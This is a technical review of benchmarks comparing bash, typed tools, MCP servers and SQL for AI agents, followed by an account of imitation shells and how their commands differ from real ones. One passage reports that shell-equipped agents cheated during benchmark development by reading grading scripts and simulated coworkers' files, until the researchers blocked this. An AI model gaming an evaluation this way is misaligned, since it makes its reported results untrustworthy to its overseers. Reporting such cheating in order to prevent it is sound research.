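| Bash | GPT-5.5 | 67.1 | 377 | $0.56 | 44.6 | 176 | $0.40 |
| Bash and saved scripts | Opus-4.8 | 67.1 | 249 | $0.35 | 46.9 | 237 | $0.50 |
| Bash and saved scripts | GPT-5.5 | 66.4 | 436 | $0.61 | 45.9 | 228 | $0.44 |
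| Programmatic tool calling | Opus-4.8 | 52.9 | 406 | $0.64 | 40.1 | 337 | $0.61 |
| Programmatic tool calling | GPT-5.5 | 45.1 | 242 | $0.54 | 37.8 | 256 | $0.48 |

Averaged over both models, bash beat typed tools by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The advantage on TheAgentCompany was spread across many tasks. Bash scored higher in 161 of the 348 task-model combinations, lower in 15, and tied in the rest.

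The difference in tokens per solved task is larger still. Opus-4.8 completely solved 24.1% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany with typed tools and 50.6% with bash. That works out to about 3.9 million tokens per solved task with typed tools and 520,000 with bash. On APEX-Agents, the figures are about 1.6 million with typed tools and 720,000 with bash.

Bash let the models put more work into each call. On TheAgentCompany, 94.3% of bash calls combined commands or used similar shell features, and 27.5% contained a loop or a condition. With typed tools alone, 16.2% of calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for bash.

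Offering typed tools alongside bash made no detectable difference to the score. The average change was −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents. Both intervals run from a loss of two or three points to a gain of about two, so a small benefit is still possible. But token use rose in every case and more than doubled for Opus-4.8 on TheAgentCompany.

Saving scripts didn't raise the scores either. On TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 created 21 reusable scripts and used 12 of them in later tasks, yet it scored slightly lower than with bash alone.

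Programmatic tool calling used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools, probably because intermediate results stayed inside the programs. It affected quality much less. Average scores rose 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany, almost entirely because of Opus-4.8, and fell 1.5 points on APEX-Agents, which could be chance. Bash scored 21.2 points higher than programmatic tool calling on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points higher on APEX-Agents.

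Part of the problem may be that the programs often failed. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of the model's calls succeeded with programmatic calling, compared with 93.3% with direct typed calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that models have trouble coordinating several calls and handling errors within a program. Each program also contained only about two typed calls.

### Why bash helped less on APEX-Agents

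Agents failed in different ways on the two benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, the common errors with all five interfaces were leaving out a requirement, misapplying a professional rule or definition, and giving a wrong number or format. A shell can help an agent extract every clause from a contract, but the model still has to interpret them. In corporate law, all five interfaces scored about the same.

On TheAgentCompany, the most common reasons agents with only typed tools failed were unfinished work and problems with access or the environment. The gap between interfaces was widest in software engineering, which is unsurprising because the typed tools let an agent read and write files, search code and list GitLab's automated test runs, but not run the code it writes.

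The design of the typed tools may also have lowered scores on APEX-Agents. Most applications there have one tool with an argument that selects the action, and a second tool that returns the schema. Liu and colleagues found that merged tools and compulsory lookups hurt many models, though mostly models weaker than those tested on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues didn't test another set of typed tools, so nobody knows how much of the 6.2 points a better set would recover.

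A shell can also inflate an agent's benchmark score by letting it cheat. During development, agents with a shell found answers in TheAgentCompany's grading scripts, which were available online, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of talking to them. Before the reported runs, Mak and colleagues blocked access to the published code and encrypted the coworkers' files.

### Two company tests with databases

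In December 2025, Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* described a much smaller test. Vercel, a cloud company, sells the sandbox in which the new version of its agent ran. The agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. The old version had 17 typed tools, including tools for searching the database's structure, finding connections between tables and checking syntax. In the new version, the model used `grep`, `cat` and `ls` to read the files that describe the data.

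The old version succeeded on four of five queries, and the new version succeeded on all five. Average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and Vercel reports 37% fewer tokens, though its rounded averages of 102,000 and 61,000 give 40%. Five queries are too few to establish a difference in success rate, since the versions differed on only one. The step counts are also hard to reconcile, because Vercel gives an average of about 12 steps for the old version, or about 60 for five queries, but says that the failed query alone took 100.

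Vercel calls the new version an agent with a single tool, but its published code contains two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other is `ExecuteSQL`, which the old version also had. The shell replaced the tools for finding out how the data was organised, but a typed tool still ran the query. Vercel says this worked only because the files were already clear and consistently named.

A month later, a test by Vercel and Braintrust, a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems, gave nearly the opposite result. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes three agents that answered questions about GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). Some questions were simple, such as how many open issues mention "security". Others required connecting a bug report with a later attempt to fix it. One agent queried an SQL database, one used bash commands on JSON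 files, and one had only basic tools for searching and reading those files.

| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Basic file tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |

The "bash" in this test was just-bash, a look-alike shell from Vercel Labs, and some of its failures came from the emulator. Commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a ten-second limit because just-bash was slow to look up information about 68,000 files. The agent also wasn't told how the JSON files were organised. Adding a description helped but didn't close the gap.

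The test had faults too. Five expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, and the scorer sometimes penalised the bash agent for finding valid results that were missing from the answer key. A data-loading error put some counts off by one. After repairs to both the emulator and the test, the two companies ran the agents again. Goyal writes that the gap narrowed significantly, but doesn't give the new scores in the text. The first scores are therefore a poor estimate of how a real shell would compare.

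A fourth agent had both bash and the database. It ran an SQL query and then checked the answer by searching the files. Goyal reports that it consistently reached 100%, whereas the agent with SQL alone occasionally made mistakes. The hybrid used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent, but only about 30% as many as the bash agent used in the first run.

An SQL tool is more like a shell than a function such as `get_issue`, in that it accepts programs in a general language that models know from training, and one query can filter, join and count thousands of records. SQL's success is therefore not really evidence for narrow tools. Its advantage over bash probably comes from the database, which has already arranged the data for such queries. With JSON files, the agent has to work out the structure and write the filtering and joining itself.

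### Does the shell win because it can do more?

According to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), command-line tools usually grant full capability by default, while MCP servers expose only the operations their developers have declared. If a task needs an operation that the server lacks, a failure is little evidence of whether the model works better with structured calls or shell text.

Researchers at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal services, tested agents on 729 tasks in three systems: ServiceNow's own platform, GitLab, and the business software ERPNext (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*). One agent used existing open-source MCP servers. Another had a shell and could send requests directly to each system's API, the interface through which other programs use it. With four models, the shell agent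 completed roughly twice as many tasks as the MCP agent.

But the MCP server for ServiceNow had no tools for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, including ordering from the company catalogue and reading dashboards. Bechard and colleagues therefore also calculated success rates for just the 444 tasks that the available tools could in principle complete.

| Model | All tasks, MCP | All tasks, shell | Feasible tasks, MCP | Feasible tasks, shell |
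|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 | 72.7 | 51.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 77.5 | 56.8 | 78.3 |

Leaving out the impossible tasks cut the gap from 35–40 points to 15–22. The tools were still restrictive on the remaining tasks. A tool for creating an incident report might accept only a few fields, although the system's API accepts dozens. If a task required one of the missing fields, the agent with MCP tools had no direct way to set it.

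Giving an agent more tools doesn't reliably improve its results. The MCP agent came closest to matching the shell agent on ERPNext, whose server had only seven tools, with general operations for creating, reading and updating any kind of record. The servers for ServiceNow and GitLab had 83 and 81 tools.

To separate the range of actions from the shell itself, Bechard and colleagues built an agent with neither a shell nor files. Its only tool, `api_call`, could send any request to the system's API. A call to create an incident might look like this:

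```text
api_call(method="POST",
         path="/api/now/table/incident",
         body={"short_description": "Printer is offline",
               "urgency": "2"})
```

This single tool is typed, but it gives the model almost the same access to the system as a shell does. Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all tasks with it and 72.7% with the shell, while Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% and 78.7%. The typed tool was also much cheaper, at $0.15 per task for Sonnet and $0.25 for Opus, compared with $0.56 and $1.22 for the shell. The similar success rates make sense because, in the ServiceNow runs with Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the agent's shell calls were `curl` commands, which sent much the same requests as the typed tool.

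The comparisons change different things, so the next table puts them side by side to help locate the cause. A positive number favours the first option. The two values from Mak and colleagues are for TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents, and those from Bechard and colleagues are for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on all 729 tasks.

| Comparison | What changes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Text commands or MCP calls (Shi and colleagues) | form of the call | no consistent direction |
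| Programmatic or direct typed calls (Mak and colleagues) | ability to combine calls | +3.5 and −1.5 |
| Shell or `api_call` (Bechard and colleagues) | files, scripts and other programs | −0.8 and −0.5 |
| `api_call` or narrow MCP tools (Bechard and colleagues) | range of requests | +40.6 and +40.0 |
| Bash or typed tools (Mak and colleagues) | all of the above | +24.6 and +6.2 |

The differences are large only where the range of actions changes. This suggests that much of the shell's advantage in these studies comes from what it allows an agent to do, rather than from models generally working better with shell text.

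Familiarity could account for some of the 40 points, because `api_call` also lets a model use what it remembers about a system's public API, while the names and arguments of the MCP tools may be new to it. Giving the shell agent the official documentation barely changed its overall success. This could mean that the model already knew these APIs or that it could work them out by trial and error.

The tasks also favoured `api_call` over the shell because most needed only a few requests and returned little data. To update 200 records, an agent with `api_call` would need 200 calls, while a shell agent could write one loop. The shell agent could also save a large result to a file and pass only the relevant lines to the model. Bechard and colleagues expect the shell to do better on such work, but their benchmark has too few such tasks to test this.

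A shell can do more than purpose-built tools, which makes it harder to tell which form suits a model better. For a developer choosing between an existing MCP server and a shell, though, that wider range is a real advantage, because nobody can foresee every operation an agent will need. It also gives a mistaken or manipulated agent more ways to do damage, which none of these scores reflect.

### Which tasks benefit?

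The case for a shell is strongest in coding. Compilers, test runners and version control are already programs, and an agent must use several of them together to find out whether a change works. Schmid's comparison and the wide gap in software engineering on TheAgentCompany both fit this, but neither shows that typed tools with the same abilities would do worse.

A shell is a better choice than an incomplete catalogue of purpose-built tools for work across business services, though a general typed tool can match the shell at lower cost when the tasks are short. The interface matters less for professional document analysis, where a developer may gain more from a better model or clearer instructions. SQL is the best-supported choice for counting and joining structured records, perhaps with a shell to check the results.

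Some tasks suit neither a shell nor an API. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, but this depends on cookies in a browser session. An agent that controlled a browser switched users in two clicks, while the shell agent failed every task of this type. Schmid likewise kept a separate tool for viewing images, because a model can't see an image from a command's text output.

Saved scripts may be worth more on unfamiliar systems than the results of Mak and colleagues suggest. When Bechard and colleagues let a shell agent keep notes and scripts between tasks, its success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, the least common of the three systems, compared with 3.4 on ServiceNow and only 1.6 on GitLab. The average cost per task on ServiceNow also fell from $0.78 to $0.44. They ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order, so the exact gains are uncertain.

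### Do weaker models benefit too?

A shell can help models well below the frontier. Bechard and colleagues also tested two open-weight models, and the shell agent again did much better than the MCP agent. It scored 46.1% against 23.4% with Gemma-4-31B, and 54.5% against 31.9% with Qwen-3.6-27B.

However, the smaller models trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by more with the shell (31.4 and 23.0 points) than with MCP tools (13.7 and 5.2 points). With a narrow tool, the model doesn't have to find the right address or construct a request. This benefit was too small to make up for the operations missing from the MCP tools, but it might be enough with a more complete set of tools.

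Adding a shell to an agent that already has other tools is riskier for a small model. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, tested agents that control a simulated Linux desktop by clicking and typing. The benchmark has 184 personal tasks, such as sending a friend money or booking a restaurant. Four models did the tasks with screen control alone and then with bash as well. The scores give partial credit, on a scale up to 100:

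| Model | Screen control only | Screen control and bash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.2 | 7.0 |

The gains for the first three models may be due to chance, because they are small and each model attempted each task only once. The drop for the 9B model is much larger. The model often mixed the two tools' formats in a single malformed call, and it scored zero on 164 of the 184 tasks when bash was available.

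Even a strong model needed guidance on when to use the shell. The agents in the table received a short instruction to use bash for reading and calculating, and the screen for carrying out the user's request. In an earlier run without this instruction, adding bash lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 24 points. The model tended to find an answer through the shell and stop, without doing what the user had asked for on the screen. The grading exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it requires visible results even where a user might accept the same work done another way. But a model that reads Pam's details from a database and never sends her the money has not done the task, however it is graded.

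## How does a built-in utility imitate a familiar program?

Most of the shell agents in these comparisons ran real programs on a real or virtual machine. A built-in imitation often doesn't need the machine, because the model receives only text. If that text and the exit code match what `grep` would have returned, it makes no difference to the model whether `grep` ran.

Some developers have rewritten the shell and its commands from scratch. Others have also replaced the disk with a database. Anthropic ships real search programs inside its product and lets the model call them by older, better-known names.

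### A shell inside a JavaScript program

Suppose the agent from the "timeout" search writes this:

```bash
dir=project/api
cat $dir/*.py | grep -c timeout
```

`cat` prints the two Python files in the folder one after the other, and `grep -c` counts the lines that contain the word, which gives 5. Real bash would start a process for each of the two programs, and `cat` would ask the operating system for the files. *just-bash*, written in TypeScript (a form of JavaScript), does all the work inside the program that runs the agent:

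1. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, a data structure that records which words belong to which command and how the commands connect. This tree holds an assignment followed by a pipeline of two commands.
2. The interpreter carries out the assignment and expands the arguments. `$dir` becomes `project/api`, and `*.py` becomes the matching names in the virtual filesystem, so `cat` receives the paths of `client.py` and `server.py`.
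3. The interpreter finds `cat` in its own list of commands and calls a TypeScript function. The function receives the arguments and a context, which includes the filesystem, the working folder, the environment variables and any text from a pipe.
4. The function reads both files from the virtual filesystem and returns their text, any error message and an exit code.
5. The interpreter hands the text to the function for `grep`, which returns `5` and exit code 0.

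Developers can add their own commands to this list with a few lines of TypeScript. For example, a shop could turn its order lookup into a command, and the model could then write `order 1234 | grep status`. The lookup is still a function the developer controls, but it works with pipes and loops like any other command.

Before running a script, a harness can also use the syntax tree to list the script's commands, or to rewrite the script so that it saves each command's output to a log.

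By default, the files exist only in memory. A developer can instead choose an overlay, which reads from a real folder but keeps all changes in memory, or give the shell direct access to a folder on disk. They can also combine several of these under different paths, such as a read-only `/mnt/knowledge` and a writable `/home/agent`. A file can also be defined by a function that fetches its contents from the web the first time a command reads it.

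Just-bash keeps only files between calls, so a command that uses a variable from an earlier call can give a misleading result. If a model sets `dir` in one call and runs `cat $dir/*.py | grep -c timeout` in the next, `$dir` is empty and the shell looks for Python files in the root directory. `cat` reports an error, but `grep` still prints 0, and a model that overlooks the error could report that the word doesn't occur. Claude Code's real shell also drops variables between calls, so this isn't a flaw of the imitation as such.

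The filesystem and the commands are separate, so a developer can replace one without the other. In *Building AI agents with just bash and a filesystem in TypeScript*, Enberg connects just-bash to AgentFS, which keeps an agent's files in an SQLite database. Enberg's company, Turso, makes the database software. When the model writes `cat /README.md`, just-bash requests the file from AgentFS, which reads it from the database. The combination also runs on services such as Cloudflare Workers, which execute JavaScript without giving it a full machine.

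For agents that need Git or the video converter ffmpeg, Enberg suggests mounting AgentFS so that it appears as an ordinary folder in the operating system. Real programs can then read and write the same database-backed files, but the developer again needs a machine to run them.

### One checkpoint for every request

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released Strands Shell in June 2026. Strands Agents' *Reduced cost, better isolation, and more resilience* presents it as a way to let agents search code and call web services without setting up a sandbox first. Strands Shell is written in Rust, and developers can load it into a Python or Node.js program as a library. It can also run as an MCP server with four typed tools, one of which accepts shell commands, so an agent may run an imitation of `grep` through a structured call.

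On Unix, a shell normally starts a program with two requests to the operating system. `fork` copies the current process, and `exec` loads the new program into the copy. Strands Shell uses neither and instead runs its commands as functions in the same process as the agent's code. A command that needs a file, a web address or a password has to request it through a component called the Kernel, which is an ordinary part of the library, not the core of an operating system.

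When the agent runs `cat /workspace/notes.txt`, the Kernel resolves any `..` and symbolic links (files that point to other files) in the path, checks that the result lies inside a folder the developer has made available, and then returns the file's contents. The developer decides for each folder whether the agent works on a copy or on the live files.

A web request involves more steps. Suppose the model writes `curl https://api.example.com/orders`, and the developer has registered a secret key for that site. The Kernel checks the address as written, then the numerical address it resolves to, and blocks private networks unless the developer has allowed them. It then adds the key and sends the request. According to Strands Agents, the key never appears in the environment variables or the command's output, so the agent can use it but can't print it.

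just-bash can also add keys to outgoing requests and restrict web addresses, and it leaves out `curl` altogether until a developer configures network access. What distinguishes Strands Shell is that one component handles files, network access and credentials together, so a developer has one place to set the rules and one place to look for mistakes.

Strands Agents' *Strands Shell* claims that the shell makes no system calls (requests to the operating system). This can be true of the individual commands but not of the whole library, because the Kernel must make them to read a live folder or open a network connection.

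Unlike just-bash, Strands Shell keeps variables, functions and the working folder between calls, so the second `cat $dir/*.py` would work. The model can also write short programs in Lua, a small scripting language. If the developer has connected other MCP servers, their tools appear in Lua as functions, which is similar to programmatic tool calling.

The same project description opens by describing agents that install dependencies, run tests and search for errors in a loop. Strands Shell can do the searching, but Strands Agents lists no package manager, compiler or Python interpreter among the shell's commands. A coding agent would still need a real machine to run most projects' tests.

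### A documentation site that looks like a disk

Mintlify hosts documentation websites, each with an assistant that answers readers' questions. The assistant used to receive only the passages that best matched a query. It got stuck when an answer was spread over several pages or depended on exact syntax that the search had missed. *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant* (Sumesh, 2026) describes how Mintlify let the assistant explore the pages as files instead.

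Mintlify's pages were already in Chroma, a search database, so it wrote ChromaFs, a filesystem for just-bash that turns each file request into a database query. just-bash still handles parsing, pipes and most commands.

Before the first command, ChromaFs loads a compressed list of every page on the site. Two of the entries in Sumesh's example look like this:

```json
{
  "auth/oauth":       {"isPublic": true,  "groups": []},
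  "internal/billing": {"isPublic": false, "groups": ["admin", "billing"]}
}
```

ChromaFs removes the pages that the current reader isn't allowed to see, then builds the folder tree in memory from what remains, so `ls`, `cd` and `find` need no database query. For a reader who belongs to no group, `internal/billing.mdx` doesn't appear in `ls`, and ChromaFs adds a matching filter to its later database queries. On a real machine, Mintlify would have had to manage Linux user groups and file permissions, or keep a separate copy of the documentation for each level of access.

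`cat` takes more work, because Chroma stores each page in chunks. ChromaFs fetches all of a page's chunks, sorts them by number and joins them. This reproduces the page exactly only if the chunks neither overlap nor leave gaps, so a company whose search database uses overlapping chunks would have to change the method. Some large API specifications are stored in the customer's cloud storage instead of Chroma. They appear in `ls`, but ChromaFs fetches them only when the agent opens them.

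Any attempt to write to a file, append to it, delete it or create a folder returns `EROFS`, the standard Unix error for a read-only filesystem. This error may well appear in a model's training data. Since the files can't change, Mintlify has nothing to clean up after a conversation, and one reader's assistant can't alter the pages another reader's assistant uses.

The difficult command is a recursive `grep`. The ordinary version opens every file, and here each file would mean a trip to the database. Suppose the agent runs `grep -ri access_token /` on a site with six pages:

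1. ChromaFs intercepts the command and reads its flags. It learns that the pattern is `access_token`, that capital letters don't matter and that the search covers all folders.
2. It turns the pattern into a database query, using a "contains" filter for fixed text or a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings) for anything else. In Sumesh's illustration, three of six pages match.
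3. It loads the chunks of those three pages into a cache together, so that the next step doesn't have to fetch them one by one.
4. It rewrites the command to name only the three pages and passes it back to just-bash, whose own `grep` searches them in memory and prints the matching lines in the usual format.

If no page matches in step 2, ChromaFs returns empty output and exit code 1, as the real `grep` would.

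A rough database search can return extra pages without affecting the final results, because the exact search that follows filters them out. But the exact search can't recover a page that the database missed. The database could miss a page when a phrase begins in one chunk and ends in the next, unless the chunks always break between lines.

Sumesh writes that large recursive searches finish in milliseconds but gives no detailed timings. A month later, Josh (2026) described a similar system in *Building a really fast virtual filesystem for AI agents*. He built it on a database from Upstash, which published his article. Each file is a document in the database, a single record holds the folder tree, and a search index handles `grep` searches. It is also read-only. He expected it to be much faster than a sandbox but published no measurements, so the case for speed still depends mainly on Mintlify's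 figures.

### What Mintlify saved

Nine out of ten Mintlify sessions started within about 46 seconds with a sandbox and within about 100 milliseconds with ChromaFs. A reader who has just typed a question might give up during the longer delay but would hardly notice the shorter one.

But the 46 seconds include copying the documentation from GitHub and other preparation, so starting the sandbox probably took only a small part of that time. Strands Agents gives startup times of about one second for a cloud sandbox and 200 milliseconds for a container under Docker, a common program for running software in isolation. Mintlify could have removed much of the delay by preparing sandboxes with the documentation already inside, but it would have had to update them whenever a page changed.

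Sumesh also estimates what sandboxes would have cost. Mintlify has 850,000 conversations a month, or 10.2 million a year. Daytona, a sandbox provider, charges $0.0504 an hour for a processor core and $0.0162 for each gibibyte of memory (slightly more than a gigabyte). One core and two gibibytes therefore cost $0.0828 an hour, which gives these totals:

| Session length | Cost per conversation | Cost per year |
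|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.0069 | about $70,000 |
| 10 minutes | $0.0138 | about $141,000 |

Sumesh's yearly figure, "north of $70,000", is for five-minute sessions, while his figure of about $0.0137 per conversation fits ten-minute sessions. Both are plausible, but multiplying the per-conversation figure by the number of conversations gives twice the yearly figure.

The estimate also assumes a new sandbox for every conversation. Sumesh calls this naive and notes that a production system would probably keep sandboxes ready and share them, so the real saving would likely be smaller. He puts the extra computing cost of ChromaFs at zero because Mintlify already pays for the database. That is reasonable while the database has spare capacity, but enough more searches would require a larger one. The comparison also leaves out the time Mintlify's engineers spent building ChromaFs.

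### Real search programs under familiar names

In Claude Code, the model could already run `grep` in a real shell, so Anthropic didn't need to imitate it. The harness still offered the typed Grep tool and a companion, Glob, which finds files by name. The model could use either these tools or the shell.

In mid-April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Claude Code switched from bundled JavaScript to a native binary, a program compiled for a particular operating system. A week later, Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) announced that the native macOS and Linux builds had replaced Glob and Grep with embedded copies of two existing open-source programs, `bfs` and `ugrep`. `bfs` is a version of `find` that searches folders level by level, and `ugrep` is a fast alternative to `grep`.

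Anthropic gives the reason as faster searches "without a separate tool round-trip". Suppose a user wants to know who last changed each file that contains "timeout". With the typed tool, the model calls Grep, waits for the list of files and then writes a Bash command that passes them to Git. With `grep` in the shell, it can do both at once:

```bash
grep -rl timeout project | while read -r f; do
  git log -1 --format='%an' -- "$f"
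done
```

The loop takes each file name from `grep` and prints the author of that file's latest change. The model makes one call instead of two, and the list of files never enters its context.

The change doesn't reduce the number of calls when the model has to read the search results before deciding what to do next. Anthropic published no timings with the announcement, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from fewer calls and how much from faster programs.

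The change may also have helped because the model no longer has to choose between two tools for the same job, though Anthropic doesn't mention this advantage.

Moving the searches into the shell also made some of the harness's work harder, because it must now infer from a command's text what the model is doing. For example, Claude Code sometimes requires the model to read a file before editing it. A call to the typed Read tool is easy to recognise, but since June a `grep` on a single file also counts as reading it, provided the command contains no pipe or redirection, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Users' permission rules also now treat searches as Bash calls, so a rule written for the Grep tool no longer covers them.

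The same June release let users ask for the typed tools again by listing Grep or Glob in the `--tools` option at launch. Until then, the new builds had silently ignored those names. Claude Code also provides the tools if the user removes Bash from the session, since the model would otherwise have no way to search, and for a subagent (a helper agent with its own context) whose tool list names them but leaves out Bash. Windows builds kept the typed tools by default.

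### Start-up, coverage and upkeep

The four products compare as follows. The start-up times come from their makers.

| | just-bash | Strands Shell | ChromaFs | Search in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | no machine or process to start | under 1 ms | about 100 ms | one new process for each Bash call |
| Commands | about 80, with optional Python and JavaScript | 25 shell builtins and 33 others | those of just-bash, without writing | any program on the machine |
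| Main upkeep | every command and option | every command and option | page list, database queries, `grep` translation | packaging two programs, permission rules |
| Arbitrary binaries | no | no | no | yes |

Start-up time matters most when sessions are short or when there are very many of them. An agent usually waits a second or more for each reply from its model, so a user is unlikely to notice whether the shell took one millisecond or 200 to start. A company that opens a new shell for every web request may notice the difference in its computing bill. If a coding agent works for half an hour, even a start-up of several seconds adds little to the total time.

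A shell that starts quickly may still run slowly, as just-bash did with a large set of files in Vercel and Braintrust's test. ChromaFs avoids part of this problem by sending the search to a database built for searching, but Mintlify had to write that shortcut specifically for `grep`. Another command that reads every page, such as `cat` with a pattern that matches the whole site, would still have to fetch them all.

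Rewriting a shell requires the most ongoing work, because the original programs have accumulated options for decades and a model may use any of them. Strands Agents describes its commands as a subset chosen for what agents do most often. It saves effort by using existing Rust libraries for regular expressions and for `jq`, a program that processes JSON, but its commands also have the same gaps as those libraries.

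ChromaFs gets its commands from just-bash, so Mintlify doesn't have to write `sed` or `sort`, but it does have to keep the page list up to date with the site. ChromaFs also parses `grep` flags itself before just-bash parses them again, and if the two ever interpret a flag differently, the database may search for the wrong thing. Anthropic has less of this work because other people develop `bfs` and `ugrep`, but it still has to package them for each system and decide when to adopt a new version.

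Of the four, only Claude Code can run any program the user has installed. just-bash can offer Python through an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a format that lets one program run another's compiled code in isolation. An agent can then run Python code it has written, but it still can't start an installed compiler or a company's own command-line program. For those, *just-bash* directs developers to Vercel Sandbox, a paid service that provides a full virtual machine. just-bash includes an interface with the same functions as Vercel Sandbox, so a developer can start with just-bash and later switch to the virtual machine without rewriting the agent.

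## What happens when the imitation and the original differ?

A model writes commands for an imitation `grep`, and interprets the results, as it learned to do with the real one. When the two programs behave differently, the model may get an error, such as a message that an option doesn't exist, and can try something else. But if the imitation returns normal-looking output and a normal exit code, the model has no reason to doubt a wrong result.

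### A search that wrongly finds nothing

Suppose a user asks an agent whether anything went wrong overnight, and the file `app.log` contains these lines:

```text
02:10 warning: disk nearly full
02:14 error: could not write backup
02:15 retrying
```

The model writes `grep 'error\|warning' app.log`. In GNU grep, the usual version on Linux, `\|` means "or", so the command prints the first two lines.

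Strands Shell searches with a Rust regular-expression library. Strands Agents notes in its list of differences from the original programs that the shell doesn't translate GNU's escapes for this library. The list doesn't include this command, but in the library's syntax `|` means "or" and `\|` means a literal vertical bar. The shell should therefore search for the text `error|warning`, print nothing and return exit code 1, as the real `grep` does when no line matches. The agent then tells the user that there were no problems overnight.

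The same mismatch can make a search return too many lines. In GNU grep's basic notation, `connect()` matches only that exact text. The Rust library treats the parentheses as an empty group, so the search would return every line that contains `connect`.

The library's missing features are less of a problem. It doesn't support backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier text, or lookaround, which checks the text next to a match without including it. The library rejects patterns that use either one, so the model should at least get an error.

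Writing `grep -E 'error|warning'` avoids the problem because it means the same in both programs. Many models probably write it this way some of the time, so the fault would appear only in some sessions.

### Other differences in Strands Shell

Strands Agents' general rule is that the shell rejects flags it doesn't support, so that a command fails instead of doing the wrong thing. The list also contains many exceptions to that principle. The table shows some of each kind:

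| Command | Original program | Strands Shell | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp -p a.txt b.txt` | copies the file and keeps its timestamps | error | loud |
| `head a.txt b.txt` | prints the start of both files | error | loud |
| `cut -d, -f1 jan.csv feb.csv` | prints the first column of both files | prints only January's | silent |
| `echo $((1/0))` | error | prints 0 | silent |
| `sed 's/a/b/2'` | replaces the second match on each line | replaces the wrong match | silent |
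| `echo 'C:\temp'` | prints the text unchanged | turns `\t` into a tab | silent |
| `date +%s` | prints the time in seconds | prints `%s` | no error, but easy to notice |

Silent differences can also affect what a script does next. Suppose a script reads the number of failed tests from a report into the variable `failed`, then publishes a new version if `[ "$failed" -eq 0 ]` is true. If the report is incomplete, the variable may be empty. Real bash prints an error and treats the condition as false. Strands Shell treats the empty value as 0, so the script publishes the new version.

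Even the rule about flags has exceptions. `mkdir` returns exit code 0 after an invalid option, and `sort -h`, which should sort sizes such as 2K and 1M, prints help text instead.

The length of the list doesn't show that Strands Shell is less accurate than its competitors, because most of them haven't published anything as detailed. A developer can at least test the listed commands before relying on them.

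### State and missing programs

Shell tools also differ in what they keep between calls. Strands Shell keeps variables and the working folder, Claude Code can keep the folder but not the variables, and *just-bash* and *go-bash* keep neither. A model trained with one of these tools may use another as if it kept the same state.

Suppose a model runs `cd build` in one call and `rm -rf *` in the next, to delete old build files. In Strands Shell, this empties `build`. In just-bash, the second call starts in the original folder and deletes the files there. If those files exist only in memory, the agent loses its working copy. But if the developer has given the shell direct access to a folder on disk, the user loses the real files. Writing `cd build && rm -rf *` in a single call is safer in both shells.

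A missing program usually causes an obvious error. When gbash, an imitation shell written in Go, doesn't recognise a command, it returns exit code 127 to the model, the usual code for an unknown command. It never runs a program from the underlying machine instead. The model may still be able to do the job with another utility.

The wording of the error also matters. If a developer hasn't configured network access, `curl` in just-bash returns "command not found", while in go-bash it returns "network disabled", which is the actual reason. A model that sees "command not found" might waste several calls looking for another download program.

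A placeholder command can be worse than a missing one. The documentation for version 0.8.0 of Bashkit, an imitation shell written in Rust, described `timeout` as a stub that still needed work in the interpreter. `timeout` is supposed to stop a command after a set time, so a model that used it may not have had that protection.

Some differences are deliberate. On Unix, `/dev/urandom` supplies as much random data as a program requests, and a script could fill the machine's memory by trying to store all of it. The Bashkit shell returns only 8 KB, according to its *Threat Model*. A script that needs 100 KB of random test data would get less than a tenth of it, possibly without an error.

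### Real programs vary too

A developer who gives a model real programs avoids the faults of an imitation, but "the real `sed`" isn't a single program. Linux machines usually have GNU sed, while macOS has a version from the BSD family of Unix systems. To replace text in a file, a model might write:

```bash
sed -i 's/timeout/deadline/' notes.txt
```

When `sed -i` is run with a replacement instruction on `notes.txt`, GNU sed edits the file. BSD sed requires a suffix for a backup copy after `-i`, so it treats the replacement instruction as the suffix, then tries to run `notes.txt` as an instruction and reports an error. With `sed -i -e`, BSD sed makes the edit but treats `-e` as the suffix and leaves a backup called `notes.txt-e`. An agent that later counts or searches the files in that folder may include the backup.

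Real shells also differ from one another. On Debian and Ubuntu, `sh` runs a shell called dash, whose `echo` turns `\t` into a tab, just as Strands Shell does. The Oils project, which is writing a new Unix shell, runs the same test scripts in several existing ones. Its *spec test index* includes a script that tries to change a read-only variable. Both bash and dash report an error, but bash still prints `hi`, while dash prints nothing. The wording of the error also differs between bash, dash and mksh.

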